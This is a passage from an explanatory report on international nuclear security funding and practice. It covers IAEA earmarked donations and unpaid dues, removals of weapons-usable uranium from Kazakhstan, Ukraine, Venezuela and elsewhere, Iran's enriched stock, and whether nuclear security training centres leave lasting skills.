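- The Agency puts its €3 million of free money into the gap, which leaves €8 million of work unfunded and €8 million unused.

The Agency describes its position in roughly the same way. In January 2025 it had shown donors a list of projects that it could not start, and it blamed the conditions on existing contributions. The €67 million in reserve therefore could not pay for these projects. The Agency intended to spend it in 2025 under its signed agreements with donors.

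Little seems to have changed by March 2026, when the EU told the Board of a "significant funding shortfall" in certain parts of the nuclear security programme and called on other donors to give more. The EU had divided its own latest contribution of €7.2 million among training and similar work worldwide, support for Ukraine and a fellowship scheme for women in nuclear science. These are reasonable choices, but because the EU also earmarks its money, it is in a weak position to complain about gaps left by other donors.

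The IAEA's Board of Governors approves a Nuclear Security Plan every four years. The IAEA drafted the 2026–2029 Plan after asking states about their needs and priorities, but the Board's approval does not commit any government to pay for any particular part of a Plan.

### The case for conditions, and against them

Donors have good reasons to attach conditions. Ministers have to explain to their parliaments what the money bought, and equipment for Ukrainian nuclear plants is easier to defend than an unrestricted contribution to the IAEA. A donor may also know the dangers it faces better than an international programme does. Because plans and missions are secret, donors find it hard to see whether a site became more secure, so choosing the activity may be their main control over how the money is used.

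The Agency cannot plan properly when it does not know which activities donors will fund. Recipients also lose influence, because a state may spend months assessing itself and agreeing on priorities, only to find that donors prefer something else. According to APLN's September 2026 column, large voluntary payments can also weaken the neutral, international character of the work, which is one of the main reasons to use the IAEA.

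Which side is right depends on how much donors would give if the Agency refused their conditions. In the invented example, conditional gifts of €30 million pay for €22 million of useful work, so unconditional gifts would do better unless donors cut their giving by more than about 27%. Nobody knows how the real donors would react. Unrestricted money nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024 while the number of donors rose from 35 to 38, so some governments seem willing to relax their conditions. But the share of unrestricted money grew by only one percentage point, which suggests that most are not.

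Some conditions do less harm than others. A donor can restrict its money to a subject, such as transport security, and let the Agency decide which countries and activities come first. The Agency is moving in this direction by combining many small requests into fewer, larger projects for a region or subject. Donors have also begun to share costs. In 2024 the Agency held 49% of its nuclear security events with money from more than one source, up from 31% a year earlier. The EU's money is earmarked but covers 2024 to 2027, which makes it less flexible than an unrestricted gift but easier to plan around if the gift may not be repeated the next year.

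### Why dues do not pay for everything

The IAEA could instead pay for all of its nuclear security work from its regular budget, which already covers part of it. Members finance that budget through compulsory dues, so countries would be less able to hold back in the hope that others will give. Only 21 states contributed to the Fund in 2024.

The members rejected that solution in 2002 and settled on voluntary contributions. One reason is that the largest contributors want to limit their dues. From the 1960s, the main Western contributors to the UN system met as the Geneva Group to restrain the growing cost of international organisations. In the 1980s they began to insist that budgets rise no faster than inflation, and later that they not rise at all. At 2% inflation, a budget frozen for ten years loses about 18% of its purchasing power. APLN's column describes how some governments held down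 the IAEA's budget regardless of real costs, then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital.

Voluntary funding suits large donors because they can choose which activities to support. The United States and China together pay about 45% of the regular budget, so they would bear the same share of the cost of any activity moved into it, whether or not they valued that activity.

The two countries' 45% share is almost certainly about $250 million. APLN's column is ambiguous, saying they account for "45% of the IAEA's annual budget - roughly USD 250 million", and the summary that the Korea Times attached to it takes $250 million as the whole budget. That would make their share about $112 million. If $250 million is their share, the whole budget is about $556 million, which fits better with a regular budget that was already about €400 million a year in the early 2020s.

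Poorer members also have reason to be wary, since many of them value the Agency mainly for its help with medicine, farming and electricity. If the budget stayed frozen at about €400 million, adding the €33 million the Fund spends each year would mean cutting everything else by about 8%. Members without nuclear industries could also complain that they would be paying for dangers others had created. A government that insists, as Iran's does, that each state alone is responsible for nuclear security could ask why its dues should pay for another country's guards.

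Supporters of dues reply that security is too important to depend on voluntary contributions. A member owes its dues whatever it thinks of a particular project, and the Agency can budget before the money arrives. This argument was strong when the large payers paid on time.

### The cash shortage of 2026

In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, told the Board that the Agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. APLN's column blames the wealthiest members, especially the United States and China, for increasingly paying their dues late. Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time, but they cannot make up for two countries that owe nearly half the budget.

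The Agency can do little about late payment. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so a government can pay a year late every year without penalty. The rule has so far prevented very long defaults, but it does not prevent cash shortages, which force the Agency to postpone or cancel work.

*Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, relied on reports of limits on American funding, not on an announced policy. It is uncertain whether any such limits also apply to voluntary contributions. If they do, the Fund would be at risk too, because the United States is one of the Agency's main voluntary donors.

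The UN has had the same trouble with the same two countries. The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* reported in July 2026 that the United States owed the UN's regular budget about $2 billion and China about $430 million. According to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, Grossi, then a candidate for UN secretary-general, said in August that dues were an obligation but that he did not find it "illogical" for Washington to withhold money from an institution whose direction it disliked. If he is right about the motive, dues do not free an organisation from its donors' influence, because a large payer can use the threat of late payment much as a voluntary donor uses conditions.

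The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons ban, is worse off. By October 2026, according to an expert quoted by Reuters, the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million in dues for the year, which left €13.6 million unpaid. The organisation was short of about a quarter of its €83 million budget, or roughly €21 million, so other members must have been late too. It had already used up a reserve of €8 million. These details come from *Iran's Araghchi Slams US for Undermining Global Chemical Weapons Watchdog* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah with a motive to embarrass Washington. But Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026) also gives the Reuters headline, which blamed American arrears for the budget crisis.

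Earmarking then made the shortage harder to relieve. El Balad's Arabic-language article *OPCW May Suspend Its Activities in January 2027* reports that Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November 2026. Both gifts went to special funds for purposes such as training and missions to Syria, so the OPCW could not use them for ordinary running costs.

These cases weaken the claim that dues are safer than gifts but do not refute it. Unpaid dues remain a debt, and a country that falls far enough behind loses its vote, whereas a government that stops giving to the Fund owes nothing. But the Fund had two years' spending in reserve at the end of 2024, far more than the OPCW had. In the short run, an earmarked reserve may protect training courses better than dues would, though the Agency cannot use it to pay its inspectors.

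Moving all nuclear security work into the regular budget could also make it one of the first things to be cut. Inspections are a legal obligation, unlike help on request, so an agency short of cash would probably postpone the help first. The activities the OPCW expected to suspend included training and similar programmes.

Combining dues with voluntary gifts gives little protection against shortfalls when the same governments supply both. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* describes how, across the UN system in 2026, members paid their dues late while large donors, including the United States, cut their voluntary aid. A wider group of donors would help more than a different method of collection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HRES 1210*, a resolution on the IAEA that provides no money itself, calls on the United States and other members to fund the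 Nuclear Security Plan reliably and to develop a strategy for attracting private gifts to the Fund.

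## When was it better to remove nuclear material than to guard it in place?

Removal was better when the owner no longer had a use for the material and another country would take it. Kazakhstan met both conditions in 1994 and Ukraine in 2010. Russia kept foreigners out of its weapons plants, but it sold 500 tonnes of uranium from old warheads as fuel for American power stations, by far the largest removal. South Africa kept its stock, and in November 2026 Iran was still refusing to let its uranium leave the country.

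### One payment or many

Guarding material in place means paying for wages, repairs and new cameras for as long as it stays there, and security can decay within a few years if the money stops. Removing it has a high one-time cost but leaves nothing at the old site that a bomb-maker could use.

An example with invented figures shows how to compare removing nuclear material with guarding it. Guarding a store costs $2 million a year. Thieves still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success each year, and a theft would cost the world $100 billion.

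- At the 5% return that Weinzierl used, $2 million a year for ever is worth $2 million ÷ 0.05 = $40 million today.
- The remaining risk costs 0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year, which is worth $200 million today.

Removal is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $240 million. In general, it is worthwhile if *R* is less than (*g* + *p* × *L*) ÷ *r*, where *R* is the full cost of removal, *g* the yearly cost of guarding, *p* the yearly chance of theft despite the guards, *L* the loss from a theft and *r* the rate of return. Most of the $240 million comes from the risk of theft despite the guards, so an expensive removal can be worthwhile even where guarding is cheap. But the result depends heavily on the assumed chance of theft. If that chance is one in a million per year, removal is worth only $42 million.

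Removal exposes the material to danger on the journey and adds the expense of guarding it at the destination. That expense is small if the destination already guards tonnes of the same material. If the journey is as risky as one year in the old store, it adds no more risk than waiting another year.

The owner considers its own gains, not the worldwide gains included in the formula. Removal saves it the guards' wages but takes away something valuable, so it will usually want payment. If it still runs a reactor on the material, it will also want replacement fuel. Someone also has to accept the cargo, which can be hard to arrange when it is radioactive waste.

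### Half a tonne of uranium in Kazakhstan

In September 1993 Vitalii Mette, the director of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, told an American diplomat, Andy Weber, that his plant held uranium. In December Weber received a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos". Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, explains that the plant had made fuel for a Soviet submarine project and that the uranium stayed there when the Soviet Union collapsed. Ulba was nearly bankrupt, and its workers went unpaid for months.

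The accounts differ slightly on the amount. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report* gives about 2,200 kilograms of mixed material containing roughly 600 kilograms of uranium-235. NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Either amount is enough for more than twenty bombs by the IAEA's measure.

RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* describes the building as secured with an antique-looking padlock. Kazakhstan had added gates and militiamen with dogs but knew that these would not stop a well-armed gang. American officials also worried about Iran. Crates of beryllium, a metal that can be used in warheads, stood in the plant, addressed to Tehran. The crates are good evidence that Iran was buying beryllium, which Ulba also made for space and missile programmes, but they don't prove that Iran was trying to buy the uranium.

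The American team first considered leaving the uranium where it was and guarding it better. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), which draws on interviews with Jeffrey Starr, the Pentagon official in charge, gives three reasons for rejecting this. New defences at Ulba would have required a huge investment. Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep, so the United States would have had to keep sending money, and it would never have been sure how safe the uranium was. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee already stored so much uranium that the Kazakh material would add little to its guards' work.

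Some American officials wanted Russia to take the uranium, which would have spared the United States legal and financial trouble. Russia did not want it. A junior official at its atomic ministry asked for a share of whatever Kazakhstan earned, and the Americans then went to more senior officials. Vice President Al Gore wrote to the Russian prime minister and deliberately did not ask permission, and President Boris Yeltsin told Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, that Russia would not interfere.

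A team of 31 Americans started repacking the uranium on 14 October 1994. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, and by 11 November they had moved it from 1,032 old containers into 448 steel drums. Trucks carried the drums to the airport on roads covered in black ice, and two military transport planes flew them to the United States on 20 and 21 November.

Removal had its own risks. The drums made the uranium safe to handle, which would also have helped a thief. Members of the team telephoned home on open lines and discussed secret details in their hotel. The uranium also remained poorly protected for the fourteen months that the operation took from Mette's first approach, including a month in which Washington did nothing after learning how much uranium there was.

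The State Department paid the plant for the uranium, partly by equipping medical facilities at Ulba and in the region around the old Soviet nuclear test site. The Energy and Defense departments covered their own costs. RFE/RL reports that the payment probably came to tens of millions of dollars, though neither government has confirmed a figure. The removal took away the material at the plant that thieves could most easily have turned into a bomb, but Ulba still needed guards for what remained. Kazakhstan also received equipment to protect and count that material.

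Kassenova attributes the operation's success to Kazakhstan's decision to live without nuclear weapons, Russia's indifference, American willingness to improvise, and trust between the two governments. Some of that trust came from the operation itself, since Kazakh officials afterwards told the Americans about spent fuel containing tonnes of plutonium and about unprotected collections of dangerous germs. Russia's indifference was lucky, because if Moscow had claimed the uranium, Kazakhstan would have had to choose between its largest neighbour and a new partner.

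### Serbia and Ukraine

The Vinča institute near Belgrade held fresh, highly enriched fuel for a Soviet-designed research reactor. Fresh fuel is easier to steal than spent fuel because it is only weakly radioactive. In August 2002 Yugoslav, American and Russian officials moved the fresh fuel to Russia, which had supplied it. In return, the Yugoslav side wanted help with old spent fuel corroding in a pool at the same institute. American law did not let the government spend its non-proliferation money on environmental clean-up, so NTI, Sam Nunn's private organisation, paid for that work.

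The spent fuel was a poor target for thieves, and a strict reading of NTI's purpose might have excluded it. But the owner's consent depended on the clean-up, and a foundation could pay for it without waiting for Congress to change the law. NTI also helped dilute another stock of Kazakh uranium, enough for about two dozen bombs. It later gave $50 million towards an IAEA-owned reserve of low-enriched reactor fuel, which the IAEA opened at Ulba in 2017. A country that can draw on such a reserve has less reason to enrich uranium itself.

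Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, promised at the April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit to give up all the country's highly enriched uranium. The last of it left for Russia in March 2012. In exchange, the United States promised low-enriched fuel and a new research facility in Kharkiv.

The American programme that had equipped three Ukrainian institutes could not have protected their uranium from Russian forces, because fences and alarms slow down thieves but do not stop an army. Russia took over the institute in Sevastopol in 2014, and in 2022 its forces shelled the one in Kharkiv and damaged the new facility. Because the uranium had already been removed, Russia obtained none of it, and nobody had to search for it under rubble.

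### Russian warheads as fuel for American power stations

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads over twenty years. That is about 860 times the amount removed from Ulba and enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Russian plants diluted the uranium until it was useless for weapons, and an American company then sold it to power stations as fuel.

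Mixing one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium with 23 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.7% uranium-235, gives 24 kilograms at about 4.4%, a normal level for power reactor fuel. Reversing this would require an enrichment plant, which no terrorist group has.

The uranium reached the power stations at no net cost to American taxpayers, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute at George Washington University. Because customers paid for the fuel, nobody in Congress had to defend a yearly grant to Moscow, and the purchase avoided most of the disputes that slowed the aid programmes. Russia was paid for each delivery, so it had no reason to divert the uranium the way it had diverted its old missile fuel to its own space launches. The last shipment arrived in December 2013, six months after Russia let the umbrella agreement for Nunn–Lugar lapse.

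Russian officials still resented the deal. When the two sides concluded the contract in January 1994, Viktor Mikhailov, by then the atomic energy minister, suggested that the United States was taking advantage of Russia's weakness and told the Americans that the battle for world uranium markets had become "a genuine hot war". He had a point, since the United States also wanted to protect its own uranium industry. However, it is easier for a country to accept a buyer who pays a disputed price than a donor who asks to inspect its facilities.

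Even this purchase covered only around 40% of Russia's highly enriched uranium, based on Mikhailov's statement in the summer of 1993 that the country might hold as much as 1,200 tonnes. Russia sold what it considered surplus, and the rest still needed guarding.

### Plutonium that nobody wanted to buy

Plutonium has no such market. Making it into reactor fuel costs more than buying ordinary uranium fuel, so a power company wants to be paid to take it. Plutonium cannot be diluted as uranium can, because there is no natural plutonium to mix it with and chemists can separate it from most other substances. The best protection is to burn part of it in a reactor and leave the rest in spent fuel so radioactive that a thief could hardly approach it.

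In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, enough for more than 4,000 bombs apiece. The dispute over liability held up the Russian half for years. The American half failed too. The Energy Department began building a plant in South Carolina to turn its plutonium into fuel, but costs kept rising and it cancelled the plant in 2018 after spending billions of dollars. By then it had begun to favour the cheaper method of mixing the plutonium with other material and burying it.

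Russia objected that the United States could dig up the plutonium and recover it. In October 2016 President Putin suspended the agreement. His terms for resuming it included an end to American sanctions and a smaller NATO presence in eastern Europe, so the method of disposal was not his only complaint. Russia formally withdrew in 2025. The Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress for money to halt the American replacement, the "Dilute and Dispose" programme, apart from its legal obligations to South Carolina.

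The uranium purchase and the plutonium agreement differed most in who would pay. Power companies wanted the uranium, so the sale continued through changes of president and disputes between the two governments over many other issues. The plutonium plan needed a new subsidy every year in both countries, and each government could stop when the other did.

### Reactors that no longer need bomb material

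Many research reactors were designed to use highly enriched uranium, which packs more uranium-235 into a small core and so produces a stronger beam of neutrons. Removing the fuel from a reactor that is still running only helps if the reactor can run on something else, so engineers convert it to fuel enriched to just under 20%. At that level, a core needs about four and a half times as much uranium as at 90% to contain the same amount of uranium-235, so the replacement fuel has to be much denser. Some of the most powerful reactors have had to wait for scientists to develop fuel that dense.

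The US Energy Department pays for conversions abroad, and its 2026 budget request still included money to convert or shut down research reactors and medical isotope plants. The department's weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), also removes material. NNSA (2026) reported that since 1996 it and its predecessors had removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries.

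That total is less than 2% of what Russia sold in the uranium deal, and it includes material that others disposed of and the Americans only checked. Weight is also a poor measure of success, because a country saves little on guards until all the material is gone. For example, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) recounts that in 1998 and 1999 the United States removed 56 spent fuel assemblies, all made with American uranium, from a Venezuelan reactor that had been shut since 1991. It left behind fuel that Britain had supplied to the same reactor, and that fuel stayed there for another 26 years.

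American officials first discussed removing the nuclear material in February 2026, when the US energy secretary visited Venezuela. Specialists from the two countries removed 13.5 kilograms less than six weeks after their first visit to the site. They drove it 100 miles to a port, and a British ship carried it to the United States, where the Energy Department plans to turn it into reactor fuel. The technical work was easy by then, and the long delay was over who was responsible for the fuel and whether the two governments would talk to each other.

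NNSA said the operation reduced the risk to the American homeland. The uranium was just above 20% enriched and contained less than three kilograms of uranium-235, about a ninth of the IAEA's figure for one bomb. The main benefit was that Venezuela no longer has any enriched uranium to guard.

Wealthy countries have given up material too. NNSA's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan* describes the clearing of a research facility at Kyoto University, a step Japan had promised at the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. In 2022 an American and Japanese team removed more than 30 kilograms from three other sites, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). Japan could have afforded guards, but it did not need the uranium.

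In May 2026 NNSA also completed a much larger shipment from Japan, 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to less than 20%. Salem (2026), in *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*, reports that it was the largest international transfer in the agency's history. The security benefit was small, because this uranium can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* presents the shipment mainly as fuel for new American reactors. Like the Russian warhead uranium, it was moved because someone at the destination wanted it.

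### Owners who refused

South Africa secretly built a handful of nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990 and kept the uranium. The Obama administration asked it to give the uranium up, and it refused, although by most of the usual tests it should have agreed. It had renounced nuclear weapons and converted its research reactor to low-enriched fuel, and in 2007 armed intruders had broken into the Pelindaba site, where it keeps the uranium. Its government objected to giving up a legal possession at the request of countries that keep thousands of warheads, and it wanted to preserve its right to enrich uranium. Offering money or fuel does little to answer these objections.

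Iran is a harder case because it can enrich more uranium after its stock is removed. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In February 2026 the United States demanded that Iran ship all its enriched uranium abroad, according to *Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said that Iran had agreed to dilute the stock instead. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the same day.

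An interim deal in June returned to dilution. According to the text American officials read out, reported in AFP's *US Says Iran Agrees To Dilute Uranium Under Peace Deal* (2026), Iran would at a minimum dilute the uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision, and the United States would work with its regional partners on a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. The officials insisted that the United States would never have to pay any of it. The sum was for ending a war as well as for the uranium, so it was not a price for the material, as the payment to Ulba was.

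Dilution protected uranium in Kazakhstan from thieves, but it would not protect against Iran in the same way. Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant, so diluted uranium would have stayed diluted. Iran has the machines and engineers to enrich its uranium again after dilution, although this would take time and inspectors might notice. Shipping the stock abroad would prevent Iran from doing this. Kazakhstan offered to store it at Ulba, the plant that had given up its own uranium 32 years earlier.

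Iran has not accepted. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026), published on 11 November, quotes Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, promising not to remove "a single atom" of the material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) summarises an IAEA report from two days later, which said that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The Agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant the day before the bombing began. If it works, Iran could use it to enrich diluted uranium again.

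The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but the uranium may have survived. Inspectors could measure the stock before June 2025 but have not seen it since.

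## Do nuclear security training centres leave lasting skills behind?

Some skills probably last, but few of the published figures could show it. Most are attendance counts or records of what attendees said about the courses some months later. In the European Union's programme, which auditors examined closely, little of the training continued after the projects that paid for it ended.

### What a support centre does

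A Nuclear Security Support Centre, which some countries call a centre of excellence, trains guards, plant managers, inspectors and customs officers. It also gives technical support, such as repairing and calibrating radiation detectors, and scientific advice. For example, a border officer whose detector goes off may need an expert to say whether the lorry is carrying stolen uranium or ceramic tiles, which are slightly radioactive.

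Several governments promised to build such centres at the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, according to Thorpe's (2026) article for NTI. The centres formed a network in 2012 with members from 29 countries. By the end of 2024, the network had representatives from 71 countries, according to the IAEA, although some of these countries were only considering opening a centre.

Donors liked training centres for two reasons. One centre can serve every nuclear site in a country, whereas donors have to buy fences and alarms for each site. A centre also avoids the kind of visits that Russia resisted, because trainees can practise in a mock storeroom that contains no secrets. The host chooses the staff and students, and foreigners can help without knowing where any real material is.

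A training centre improves security only if its graduates go back to sites with working equipment and managers who listen to them. The donor usually can't see whether this happens.

### Who pays and who runs it

Japan opened a centre within its atomic energy agency in December 2010, and South Korea opened an academy in 2014. Both are national institutions that also teach foreigners, as is Rosatom's Technical Academy in Russia. Rosatom's *Education Drives Nuclear Energy* says that more than 1,900 people from over 60 countries completed its international programmes with the IAEA between 2019 and 2024. These courses covered nuclear subjects generally, and Rosatom has commercial reasons to train people from countries that may buy its reactors.

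China built its centre with American help. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed on it in January 2011, and it opened in a Beijing science park in March 2016. China provided 65% of the money and the United States 35%, according to Dong (2016), *Nuclear training center on display*. American equipment there includes a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight and can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. Four American national laboratories and the Pentagon's threat reduction agency contributed equipment and expertise, according to Sandia Labs, one of the four. Marlow, Giaquinto and colleagues, American and Chinese specialists who worked on the project, write that a Chinese state body, the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, was responsible for building, running and maintaining the centre.

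The Washington Times (2013) reported doubts about whether American taxpayers should pay for a security centre in China, the world's second-largest economy. China could certainly have afforded the whole building. The American money is easier to defend as a way to gain a say in the design and regular contact with the people who protect Chinese nuclear material.

The IAEA opened its own centre at Seibersdorf in October 2023. Fifteen donors gave extra money for it, and others gave equipment or services (World Nuclear News, *IAEA unveils nuclear security training centre*). The Agency first compared what countries needed with what the national centres already taught, then chose courses to fill the gaps (IAEA, *NSTDC Catalogue of Training Courses*). For example, trainees can practise in a simulated control centre. By the end of 2024 the centre offered 28 courses and workshops.

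The table compares the published numbers. The yearly averages are rough.

| Centre | Who runs it | People trained | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom Technical Academy | Russia's state nuclear company | Over 1,900 in international programmes, 2019–2024 | About 320 |
| Beijing | A Chinese state body | Over 3,000, including 800 foreigners, from 2016 to early 2020 | About 800 |
| Seibersdorf | The IAEA | Over 700 in 2024, including visiting experts | 700 |

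The figures for Beijing come from the IAEA Bulletin's *Nuclear Security* (2020). When the centre opened, Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016) reported that it could train about 2,000 people a year, so it ran at roughly two-fifths of capacity in its first four years. About a quarter of the trainees came from abroad, so most of the benefit went to China's own nuclear industry.

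Seibersdorf hosted 34 of the IAEA's 58 international training events on nuclear security in 2024 and, according to the European Union, again hosted more than half in 2025. This could have taken work away from national centres. The IAEA's Collaborating Centres for nuclear security, national institutions that agree to train people or do research with the Agency, hosted 16 training events in 2024, down from 24 the year before. But the Agency held 157 training events in total, a quarter more than in 2023. Its percentages imply that international events increased from about 33 to 58, and national and regional ones from about 92 to 99. Most of Seibersdorf's events therefore seem to be additional to national and regional training.

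### Why a trained person is not a trained country

Staff turnover can quickly undo a training course. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country trains ten customs officers to find smuggled uranium, and each year one in five of those remaining moves to another job. After three years, only about five would be left.

- After five years, 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3 of the original ten are still in the job.
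- To keep all ten posts filled with trained people, the country must train two new officers every year.
- If it gets only one place a year on a course abroad, the number of trained officers falls towards 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, half of what it needs.

The best argument for a national centre is that it can repeat the same course every year in the local language. International courses cannot train enough people. In June 2026, 27 people from 25 countries attended a Seibersdorf course on explaining nuclear security to the public, according to Halldale's *IAEA Holds First Public Communication Training* (2026). Nearly every country sent one person, and if that person changes jobs, the country may lose everything it gained from the course. In 2024, 163 countries nominated 2,990 people for the IAEA's nuclear security training, or about 18 per country across all subjects.

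The IAEA tries to reach more people by training instructors. It ran eight such courses in 2024, seven of them at Seibersdorf. If 15 graduates of one course each taught 20 colleagues a year, together they would reach 300. But this works only if someone in their home country gives the new instructors time, a classroom and students.

### What the trainees report

Participants in 129 of the IAEA's training events in 2024 gave them an average rating of 4.74 out of 5, compared with 4.75 and 4.76 in the two previous years. Participants clearly like the courses, but such similar averages are little help in judging which courses work, and trainees can enjoy a course without getting better at their jobs.

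The Agency also asks trainees, at least six months after their training, how they have used what they learned. It sent its 2024 survey to about 2,800 people and reported that the training was relevant to their work and that practical exercises were more useful than lectures. In a separate assessment of its computer security courses, 97.6% of participants had applied what they learned or intended to, and 52.4% had worked on updating or writing security, contingency or emergency plans.

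The second percentage is better evidence because it counts people who had updated a plan, not people who only intended to act. Even so, many people who attend a computer security course write such plans as part of their job, and some would have updated them anyway. Six months is also too short to reveal much turnover. A survey after five years that asked how many graduates still held the same kind of post would be cheap and far more informative.

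A better test would be to stage the same mock break-in at a site before the training and again two years later. The host government could do that, but would have good reason to keep the results secret. The American ratings of Russian sites came closer to a real test, because they covered maintenance and procedures as well as training.

### What auditors found in the European programme

The EU started its own Centres of Excellence in 2010 to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks outside its borders. The centres are networks rather than buildings. Eight regional secretariats bring together officials from neighbouring countries, and the EU pays for projects, many of which include training. The programme's budget was €109 million for 2009–2013 and €130 million for 2014–2020.

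The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reviewed the EU's CBRN Centres of Excellence scheme twice. In 2014 it examined how the EU had set the scheme up and was generally positive about what the scheme could contribute, according to EU Monitor's *EU’s initiative for tackling safety threats (CBRN) should be carefully nurtured*. For the second review, *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018), auditors visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon and surveyed officials elsewhere.

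They found that most partner countries had formed a national team that brought different ministries together, and that Zambia had revised its law, which led to a national counter-terrorism centre. These achievements changed institutions more than individual skills, and they may last longer because a law stays in force after the official who drafted it leaves.

The training did less well, and only a handful of training activities, including courses for instructors, had continued after their project ended. Most projects had no plan for sustaining their results, and national governments had little money for the subject. Some countries also lacked basic equipment, so their staff learned techniques they could not use at home.

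Organisers also repeated introductory courses in several projects without reusing the earlier material, mainly because of poor record-keeping. The EU's website for project documents was so incomplete that contractors often could not find out what others had already taught. The EU has since tried to avoid similar overlap with the IAEA's training centre at Seibersdorf. The EU's own centre, EUSECTRA, worked with the IAEA to compare what each offers, and they planned a joint course on identifying nuclear material for November 2026.

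The auditors wrote that a lack of clear goals or measures made it "impossible to assess" whether partner countries had become better at dealing with these dangers. Yet they also concluded that the scheme had helped to reduce them. These statements are consistent only if the conclusion rests on what the projects did, not on measured results. The official evaluations could not supply those results. Evaluators worked from documents without visiting anyone, a third of the evaluations were incomplete because documents were missing, and the final ones came an average of 19 months after the last project report.

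The EU also spread its money more thinly. Between the two audits, the number of partner countries grew from 43 to 58 while the average yearly budget fell from €22 million to €19 million, which cut the budget per country from roughly €500,000 to €330,000. In 2014 the auditors had recommended concentrating the money on the regions most important to the EU's own security. The European Commission agreed but continued to accept projects in the order they arrived.

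These findings apply only partly to a centre such as Beijing's. A contractor on a short EU project has no reason to repeat a course after the last payment, whereas a permanent centre still has staff and classrooms to use. Many of the European courses also covered chemicals and disease.

Dependence on a sponsor is a more general problem. The EU stationed six experts at its regional secretariats to organise exercises and national meetings. Partner countries valued them, but the auditors warned that this support could not last indefinitely. Seibersdorf has many donors but relies heavily on voluntary contributions, and the IAEA lists planning for the centre's long-term resources among its tasks. Beijing's centre is less dependent on a sponsor because a Chinese state body runs it and the United States paid less than half of the set-up cost.

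### Did the Beijing centre keep China and the United States talking?

Supporters reply that centres are worth having even if nobody can measure the skills they produce, because they keep people in contact when politics stops other work. In 2016 Art Atkins, then responsible for nuclear security abroad at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, predicted that support centres would be the "workhorses" that kept attention on nuclear security after the last summit (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Training Centers Key to Post-Summit Security*). The Beijing centre is a good test, because relations between its two sponsors soon got much worse.

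In 2018 Washington heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing technology theft and possible military use, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The two governments had built the centre together, but it did not keep them talking. By 2026, competition between them had "derailed official engagement on nuclear security" (NTI 2026). Thorpe adds that they would find it exceedingly difficult to build a similar centre together today.

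The Beijing centre did help to keep some experts talking. Since 2018 Chinese and American specialists have met several times in a track II dialogue, where participants do not speak for their governments. They met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, with its operator as a co-host, and discussed artificial intelligence in nuclear security, the protection of small reactors and a coming review of the main treaty. Both delegations insisted that armies should never attack nuclear facilities.

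Such a meeting is useful but cannot commit either government to anything. NTI, which published both accounts, helped to organise the meeting and so had an interest in presenting it as a success. The specialists could have met elsewhere, so the centre's main contribution was probably its operator, a Chinese state body whose staff had worked with American laboratories for years and were willing to host them again.

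The training was less vulnerable to the dispute between the United States and China. In September 2019, a year after the export restrictions, the centre's Chinese operator became an IAEA Collaborating Centre, which gave it an international partner besides the Americans (IAEA's *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre Supports International Training Efforts*).

Something similar happened in Russia, where the IAEA extended its agreement with its Collaborating Centre for nuclear security in 2024, ten years after Russia stopped most American work at its sites. In both countries, ties with the IAEA lasted better than official ties with the United States. But American visitors could sometimes tell whether the alarms at a Russian plutonium store still worked, and a Russian instructor who teaches foreign students can't give outsiders that information.

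## Why did politicians oppose paying for other countries' weapons security?

American opponents thought the money would help a rival and was needed more at home. They rarely stopped the programme. Congress approved most of what presidents requested, but its conditions blocked new contracts for months in 2002, and its refusal to pay for a chemical weapons plant delayed construction by two years. Russian officials had their own objections, which did more to stop the work than anything Congress did.

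### How a failed plan passed twelve days later

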